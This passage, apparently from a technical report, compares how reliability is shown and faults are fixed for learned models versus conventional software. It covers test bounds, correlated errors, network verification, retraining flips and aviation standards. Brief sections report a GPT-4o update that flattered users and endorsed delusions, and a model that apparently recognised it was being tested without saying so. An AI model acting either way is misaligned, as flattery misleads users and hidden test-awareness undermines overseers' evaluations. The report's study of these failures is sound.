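Nobody seems to have repeated Wallace and Kuhn's count for a large sample of learned components that failed in use. Such a study would do more than any of the experiments above to settle whether testers can find these failures by covering combinations of conditions. Manufacturers would need to supply records of several hundred failures, with the original sensor data and the exact model version for each.

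Researchers would have to agree on the list of features before seeing any of the failures. Otherwise one team would count two conditions for the white truck and another would count four. With an agreed list, they could use a method engineers already apply to conventional software. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* that the trigger for a failure must be a combination that appears in failing tests. In a deterministic program, any combination that also appears in a passing test cannot cause the failure by itself, so engineers can rule it out.

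That last step would go wrong with scene features, because the same description can fit a success and a failure. For such cases, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker suggest counting a combination if it is much more common among the failures. Suppose a car missed a pedestrian in a dark coat, at dusk, beside a parked van. Engineers could stage or simulate 200 new scenes with all three features, and 200 more for each pair without the third. If the detector missed the pedestrian in 120 of the scenes with all three features but in only four or five scenes of each other set, the failure would count as having three conditions. If it missed the pedestrian in only five of the 200 scenes with all three, the features would not explain the failure, and the researchers would record that they could not name a trigger.

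They would need to do the same for conventional components with similar functions, such as a programmed radar obstacle detector. A longer list of features tends to produce higher counts, so the absolute numbers would mean little without that comparison. The researchers should also report how many failures they had to leave out for lack of data, since the 233 missing cases are the main weakness of the original figures.

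If one to three conditions triggered most of the learned failures, as with the medical devices, developers could test for them with a few thousand well-chosen scenes, and the view that these are ordinary design faults would be much stronger. If a large share of the failures had no trigger that anyone could name, that would support the view that learned components fail in a new way. The rotated digits suggest that many failures could be somewhere in between. An engineer can state the condition in a few words, such as "rotated 45 degrees", but the network still classifies nearly half of those images correctly.

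## How much reliability can be shown

Testers who cannot identify the dangerous combinations in advance can still run a system for a long time and count its failures. If it never fails, they can put an upper limit on how often it would fail in use. The calculation is the same for conventional software and learned models.

### Failure-free testing

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and testers try n inputs that match real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is larger, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p. The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can conclude only that the rate is probably below one failure per 333 hours.

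The usual target for catastrophic failures of a system on a civil aircraft is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, with no changes to the software. The target is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

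Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To see whether debugging could also shorten the wait, they measured how the failure rates of six programs from an earlier experiment fell as programmers removed bugs, then extended the trend to the aviation target. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

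Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. Anyone more confident must have reasons from outside the test.

Some systems need far less testing. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its reliability is measured by how often it fails when called on. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines that allow no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim. Faster computers have made large simulated tests easier to run, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and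 Strigini, 2011) warns that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the method used to judge which outputs are correct.

The bound assumes that test conditions match conditions in use and that the software stays the same. Even if some type of failure never occurred in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, the bound would limit its rate only to about one per 90 million miles. The software also changed repeatedly over that distance.

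### What fills the gap for conventional software

Aviation regulators accept software that nobody has shown to meet the billion-hour target. DO-178C, like DO-178B, sets levels of care for development rather than an error rate. In a comment on a 1992 draft of DO-178B, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot confirm it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later conceded that some people called this a caricature.

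Good practice surely helps, but it is hard to say how much. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten products and all ten proved reliable enough. If the company started with no opinion about the method, it should give an eleventh success a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That is far below the near-certainty an aircraft needs, and even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

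Service history is better evidence, though the 3/n rule still applies. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million hours in a decade. If a component never fails in that time, its failure rate is probably below one in 10 million hours, but that limit is still a hundred times the target rate. The history may also not transfer to a new product. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed when it was reused on Ariane 5.

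Reviews and proofs can support a different claim, that the program contains no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that much recommended practice provides evidence of this kind. Such evidence bears on the chance that a program is perfect, but it is little help in judging whether an imperfect one fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. Like Graydon and Holloway, they found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. For example, nobody was systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

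Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think that using probabilities for design faults dangerously tempts people to delude themselves. Others have defended DO-178B by arguing that it is impossible to show that the target has been met. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices already requires judging which one makes accidents less likely, so the probabilities cannot be avoided.

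Learned components have partial equivalents for each type of evidence.

| Evidence | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Records of requirements, design and tests | Records of data collection, labelling and training, with a shorter track record |
| Review | Engineers can read the code | Engineers can review the data and the surrounding code, but not the weights |
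| Proof | Can cover all the requirements of a small program | Covers those properties that engineers can state |
| Service history | Counts while the software and its conditions stay the same | The same, but frequent retraining keeps restarting the count |

Developers of most learned components cannot base a safety claim on the hope that the software has no faults. A hospital team that has carefully reviewed a small program for comparing beam settings can reasonably hope that the program has no faults left. The developers of a pedestrian detector that got ten of 10,000 test images wrong know that it is imperfect. They have to either argue that its failure rate is low enough, though testing cannot establish a rate as low as aviation requires, or base the safety claim on something outside the network, such as a runtime monitor. This is a real difference between the two kinds of software, but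 it matters less if the hope of perfection is unjustified for conventional software too.

### Accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report a model's accuracy on test images. Suppose a detector is wrong on one frame in a thousand and its camera takes 30 frames a second. The detector processes 108,000 frames an hour and gets about 108 wrong. Even if it had a perfect score on 10,000 test images, the 3/n bound would still allow an error rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 32 wrong frames an hour.

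Neither number is a rate of dangerous failures. If the 108 errors are single frames scattered through the hour, the car's tracking software can fill in each missing thirtieth of a second, and probably nobody is at risk. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one is likely to miss them in the next. The 108 errors could instead come as three runs of 36 frames, each lasting 1.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time. If errors were independent, a run that long would almost never happen.

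Many errors are also harmless because they concern someone far from the car's path. To work out the danger from the accuracy, engineers would have to estimate how many runs of errors occur and what share of them matter. Suppose a car's accuracy is 99.9% and it has three runs of errors an hour. If one run in 1,000 hides a pedestrian the car is about to hit, the car has a dangerous failure about every 330 hours. If only one run in 10 million does, it has one about every 3.3 million hours.

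Butler and Finelli give a formula for converting in the other direction. If a program handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − e^(−Kpt). Suppose a flight control program handles ten inputs a second and its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. It must then fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. No collection of test images is close to that large. The formula assumes that p never changes. It also treats every error as a system failure, so it overstates the risk from a detector whose errors are mostly harmless.

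An average failure rate can also hide clusters of failures in conventional software. The ticket machine that does not recognise 29 February fails on one day in 1,461. If it sells the same number of tickets every day, it is right 99.93% of the time, but it fails for every driver who uses it on 29 February.

### Programs that fail together

Redundancy would offer a way around the bound if programs failed independently. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and the system takes a majority vote once a second. If their failures are independent, two of them fail on the same input with a probability of about 3p², and Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm each program's failure rate in a few weeks and work out the system's rate from those. Without independence, the system's chance of failing in a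 given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked much more thoroughly.

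Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together in about 127 cases. Programs from different universities often failed on the same case, so a shared teacher cannot fully explain the joint failures.

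Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

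Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Other groups' experiments have since confirmed the main result.

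*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 programs they wrote were ordinary code, not learned components. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected under independence. A single program failed 387 times on average. Voting among three reduced the average to 131, about a threefold improvement, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one by the 3p² formula, an improvement of several hundred times.

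### Errors that trained models share

Separately trained models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Expected by chance | Observed |
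|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Cases where at least two of 27 student programs failed | 127 | 1,255 |
| Ron and colleagues | Cases where at least two of 48 AI-written programs failed | 115 | 429 |
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same answer when two models were both wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same answer when two models were both wrong | 13% | 42% |

The two kinds of figure are not comparable, because the program studies count how often failures coincide, while Kim and colleagues start from questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculate their chance figures by assuming that all the wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of an exam. More worryingly, they found that accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when different companies had built them on different designs. An engineer who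 picks the two most accurate models for a redundant pair may therefore get less diversity than expected.

A majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

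*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is only rough.

Language models are also very different from pedestrian detectors. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a way to measure shared errors in detectors for driving. In its example, two detectors look at a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. A rule that accepts anything either detector reports would recover the bicycle but raise more false alarms. No voting rule can recover the dog,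 so the share of objects that all the detectors miss limits the best possible result, here to two objects out of three.

Shared errors therefore occur among conventional programs as well as learned components. Multiplying the separate failure rates of three programs, or of three networks, cannot show that together they meet the aviation target.

### Proofs about networks

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those nobody has tested, so it avoids the 3/n bound. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An experimental version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five instructions: four turns and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

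In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues listed ten properties the networks should have. One is that a network should never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, which no number of test flights could do.

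Checking a network of 300 neurons is difficult because they have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns. Modern tools avoid trying them all by calculating limits on the neurons' outputs. For example, a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, a second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

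1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This limit is too loose to prove the property.
2. The tool splits the problem at x = 0. When x is positive, the second neuron is off and the total is at most 1.
3. When x is negative, the first neuron is off and the total is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

Larger networks need many more splits. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 round of this annual competition for these tools allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. The leading tools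 combined limits with splitting, as they had in the 2025 competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It has been a benchmark since 2022, so the maximum size has not grown since then. The questions about it are much narrower. Each is about whether slight changes to certain pixels, from a single pixel up to the whole image, can change the network's answer for one particular photograph.

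Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation even for smaller networks. One set of networks in the competition sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. Their developers trained them to make proofs easier. The table compares their ordinary accuracy with the share of pictures they provably classify correctly even when every colour value may change by up to a few levels out of 255.

| Network | Allowed change | Right on the original picture | Provably right after any allowed change |
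|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Wide | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Wide | 8 levels | 57.7% | 34.6% |

For the wide network at 2 levels, the tool also ran out of time on 14% of the pictures. The figures in the last column are themselves test scores. Each proof covers one picture and its near-copies, and almost certainly none will cover the next picture the camera takes. To estimate how often the network would be right on new pictures, engineers have to sample again, and the 3/n bound still applies.

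The tools can be wrong too. The winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid example, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding system, gave none. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while real computers round numbers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

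The main limit is that somebody has to write down the property to be proved, and better tools would not remove it. "Straight ahead and flying towards the drone" is easy to express when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For camera images, the competition includes a small object detector, and the property is that it still finds a given object after slight changes to the image. An engineer can state that without defining the object, because a person has already identified it in the original image. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, the engineer would first have to specify which of all possible images contain one.

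## Whether a fault can be found and repaired

Tests, statistics and proofs all miss some failures, which users then discover. The manufacturer then has to find the cause, remove it and show that the rest of the product still works. The ticket machine's programmer could do all three with one line of code about February. Faults in real conventional software are sometimes nearly that simple, and Heartbleed is one of the best documented examples.

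Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that a large share of websites used. The library let one computer send another a short message and get it back, to check the connection was still open. The message included a number giving its length, and OpenSSL didn't check that number against the message's actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory, which might include passwords.

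A Google engineer reported the fault at the start of April 2014, and the OpenSSL team released a corrected version on 7 April. The central change, slightly simplified, was this check:

```
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > received_length)
    return 0;
```

Here "payload" is the length the sender claims, and the other numbers allow for the message's header and padding. If the total is more than the server received, the server discards the message. Soon afterwards a contributor wrote a regression test, which developers rerun after later changes to check that an old fault has not returned. The test sends a message with a false length and fails if the server sends any data back.

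OpenSSL's code is public, so anyone can trace the fault from the report to the line of code to the test. A reviewer can also see that the new check affects only messages with a false length.

Patches can create faults too. Wallace and Kuhn attributed 6% of the medical device faults they studied to the impact of a change. So although most later software recalls ended in a new version or a patch, that does not show that the patches worked. Users sometimes refuse new versions. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines have for years avoided the latest flight management software for the Boeing 737 MAX because of its glitches, and have kept a version from nearly a decade ago.

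According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, a glitch can make an automated guidance system disengage during an aborted landing. The airline WestJet first encountered it in November 2024. The FAA reviewed it in October 2026 and decided it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear.

### What a fix can be for a trained model

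Suppose a car's pedestrian detector often misses people in wheelchairs. Its developers would probably start by retraining it.

1. They replay the recorded images and confirm that the model misses the same people again.
2. They look for what the misses have in common, collect more images of that kind and label them, keeping some back for testing.
3. They add the rest to the old training set and train again, starting either from the existing weights or from scratch.
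4. They test the new model on the wheelchair images they kept back and on all the old test images.
5. They list the old images that the new model now gets wrong.

The last step is easy to skip if the overall score has gone up, even though retraining may have changed the model's output in cases unrelated to wheelchairs.

The developers could instead leave the model unchanged and add a rule, for example that the car must treat any slow object on wheels as a pedestrian, but the car would then brake for some shopping trolleys. Such a rule also depends on how the current model behaves, so the next retraining may break it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more careful wrapper for models that answer questions about images. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a veto that can only replace an answer with a refusal. The developers set the veto's threshold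 on separate images to limit how many correct answers it blocks. Refusing to answer a question is useful when the answer would be wrong, but a moving car still has to choose an action.

They could also narrow the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway trips. This prevents the failure while the car stays inside the new limits, even if nobody knows the cause. But it can also move risk elsewhere, because a car that may not use freeways spends more time on city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

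The closest equivalent to changing a line of code is to edit the weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the same weights contribute to many other outputs, so an engineer can't check the edit by looking at it and has to test the whole model again. Specifying the change is also much easier for a single fact than for what a person in a wheelchair looks like. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes a cruder method for reducing the damage from retraining, which is to mix the old model's weights with the new one's.

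### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) showed that retraining produces negative flips even when the task and the data stay the same. It compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images and correct errors on another 5.2%.

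Retraining a smaller network caused new errors on 6.4% of the test images, or about 9% of those the old model had got right. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, there would have been new errors on about 21% of all the images. Shared errors between separately trained models therefore limit the damage from retraining.

Yan and colleagues reduced the flips by adding a penalty during training when the new model's outputs differed from the old model's. The penalty was larger on training images that the old model had classified correctly. Flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of the test images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging many networks, in both the old version and the new, brought flips down to 1.7% but needed about 16 times as many parameters, and no method removed flips entirely.

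Flips are more common when developers teach a model new categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary retraining on a standard image collection, 9.2% of the test images from the original categories went from correctly classified to misclassified. Their method gives the new categories a bonus score during training, which makes the model separate the old categories by a wider margin, and removes the bonus afterwards. The model also learns from two others, the old model and one trained normally on all the categories. The method reduced flips by about a third, to 6.1%, with almost no change in overall error.

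These experiments used image collections built for research. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, used six tests to examine five real updates to small language models from four companies. The table gives one result for each update and includes the lowest and highest of the 30 flip rates. These rates are percentages of the answers the old model got right, so they are higher than percentages of all cases would be.

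| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School maths | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Harder maths | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice questions | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

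Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. On one multiple-choice test, the models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. Luck is a less convincing explanation for working programs, and the updates lost at least 10% of those too.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, and no single signal worked for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In three trials, choosing those inputs with the better of two signals repaired between 29% and 40% of the flips. Only one trial gave a clear net gain, because the old model also failed on inputs the new one had got right.

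Larger commercial models have the same problem. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answered a search query, using the same instructions each time. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28% of the grades went from right to wrong under one set of instructions. This must be 28% of all grades, rather than 28% of the older model's correct grades as the paper describes it, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points. On that reading, the newer model wrongly graded about half of the passages that the older one had graded correctly.

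Under a second set of instructions, the same update improved accuracy slightly. Updating from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke only 2.3% of grades under the first set, so small updates can be fairly safe. Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave nearly identical scores, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

An updated model can also fail on adversarial examples that the old model withstood, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes.

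### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains a bad model update in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared toward pleasing users at the expense of good advice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users saw it praise almost any idea and even support delusions and destructive plans.

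The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains the model partly by scoring its responses with a weighted set of reward signals and adjusting it towards responses that score well. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

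The combined model then did well in most pre-release checks. It generally scored well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

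OpenAI said it had given too little weight to the expert testers' doubts and had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published specification for the model discouraged sycophancy. The missing test was an ordinary omission. A traceability record linking every requirement to a test would have revealed it, whether or not anyone could read the model's weights. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

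The diagnosis is much less certain than the one for Heartbleed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Engineers could test the explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but OpenAI's account does not mention such an experiment. Restoring the old version worked without a diagnosis, but it also removed whatever the update had improved. Restoring an earlier version would not help the developers in the wheelchair example if every earlier version of their detector had the same weakness.

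A lasting correction has risks too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to keep a correct answer when a user merely objects can make it worse at changing a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence.

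### Looking for the cause inside the model

Engineers can learn a good deal about a failure without looking inside the model, by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. They can also ask another model to describe the mistakes, as Yu and colleagues did for thousands of flips in the Gemini models. Under the first set of instructions, the most common description, applied to 31% of the flips, was that the newer model had given too much weight to one aspect of the passage. A developer can learn from this what kind of mistake to test for, but not why the update caused it.

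Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. For years some of them hoped to work out a network's mechanisms piece by piece, which would have given engineers something close to readable code. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal towards more immediately useful work (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

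Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It changed its focus partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators learn less by reading it.

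*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of the more promising tools, which translates a model's internal activity into text. It uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the more information about them the description must contain.

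The tool helped Anthropic diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release, including cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. In another trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

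That is real progress in diagnosis, though finding a planted cause is probably easier than finding one nobody intended. The training rewards only the accuracy of the recovered numbers, so it doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other methods. Lindsey writes that tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The method needs a model that can write, so it can't simply be applied to a pedestrian detector.

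Even a correct description is only part of the diagnosis. Engineers who learn that a model believed it was in a test still have to find out what in its training produced that belief and how to change it. Lindsey adds that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". It may correct the behaviour only in the situations the developers trained on.

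### Conventional faults that nobody finds

Faults in conventional software can be harder to trace than Heartbleed. In 2010 NASA engineers began examining the electronic throttle controls of Toyota cars after reports of sudden acceleration. They had more than 280,000 lines of readable code and spent ten months on the work, but found no electronic fault that explained the reports of dangerous acceleration. They warned that this did not prove there was none. In a 2013 lawsuit, expert witnesses argued that corrupted memory could stop part of the software and leave the throttle open. Nobody has shown that this happened in a particular crash.

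Some conventional faults depend on the exact timing of two events and disappear when an engineer tries to reproduce them. Failures of a frozen network are easier to reproduce. Large conventional systems also contain code whose authors left long ago, and a small change to it can have effects that no reviewer predicts.

Being able to read the code doesn't guarantee that engineers will find a fault. The advantage of readable code is clearest after they have found it, because they can then often make a small change and limit what they need to retest. With a trained model, they may know exactly which images fail and why those images are unusual, but still have to change the whole model to correct the errors.

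### Counting repeat failures

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a failure recurs after a fix. There seem to be no comparable recurrence figures for conventional and learned components. Counting incidents would not provide them, as Waymo's repeated school-bus updates show.

Researchers would first need to agree on what counts as the same failure, since a broad label such as "closed lanes" in Waymo's case can cover several causes. Before releasing a fix, developers should therefore write down the condition they claim it corrects, and someone outside the company should compare later incidents with that description.

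A fair comparison also needs many encounters with the condition after the fix. Suppose a detector missed 2% of wheelchair users before a fix. By the 3/n rule, 150 encounters without a miss would show only that the new rate is probably no higher than the old one. Showing that the new rate is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 encounters without a miss.

For both code patches and retrained models, researchers should also count what each fix broke, by running the same test cases before and after and dividing the number of new failures by the number of cases that used to pass. If 5% of failures came back after retraining and 4% after a code patch, and both kinds of fix broke about as much, regulators would have little reason to treat the two repairs differently. If retraining failed five times as often, they could reasonably require a full retest after every change to a model. Medical device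 makers with pre-approved change plans already have to set out how they will test updates to their models, so researchers could start with their records.

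## How aviation is adapting DO-178C

Aviation's standards bodies are leaving DO-178C unchanged and writing a new standard for the part of development it does not fit. The EUROCAE and SAE group that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is drafting the new standard as ED-324/ARP6983. Engineers would still use ARP4754 to develop an aircraft's systems, ARP4761 to assess their safety, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. The new standard goes between the system level and the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare it to DO-297, which added a similar layer for computers that several aircraft systems share.

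The standard is late. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides the group presented to the FAA that August. The number does not show how many were serious objections. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from non-members as well. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved to the third quarter. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the group's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion report on use cases has slipped from mid-2026 to June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to work without it.

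### The machine learning constituent

The draft applies to what the group calls a machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance. It includes the data processing because a model may fail if a program starts to crop or brighten camera images differently, even if the model's weights haven't changed. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be one part of a single program.

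An invented example shows how its development would work. A company wants to build a camera system that warns pilots about light aircraft nearby.

1. **System and safety.** Engineers work out what could happen if the system missed an aircraft or gave a false warning, and set the assurance level accordingly.
2. **Requirements.** The constituent must detect at least 98% of light aircraft at 3 kilometres. Its operational design domain is daylight, with visibility of at least 8 kilometres. Reviewers check that these requirements are correct and complete.
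3. **Data.** The developers specify the aircraft types, backgrounds and sun angles they need, collect the images and check the labels. They keep the training, tuning and test images separate.
4. **Training.** They choose a type of model, train it and freeze it. They record which data and settings produced each version.
5. **Verification.** They test the frozen model on images that played no part in its training, including difficult ones. They also check the data sets against the specification in step 3.
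6. **Implementation.** Programmers write the code that runs the model on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C. The developers check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one.
7. **Integration.** Engineers test the complete warning system in its operating conditions.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The group adds a second V for the learned model and calls the result a W.

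The check in step 6 has no close equivalent in ordinary programming. Suppose the trained model detects 98.4% of aircraft when it runs on the developers' machines, but only 97.7% on the aircraft's smaller computer, which stores each weight with less precision. Every line of code may be correct, but the constituent no longer meets its requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can do this check only once the pieces of software and hardware are together.

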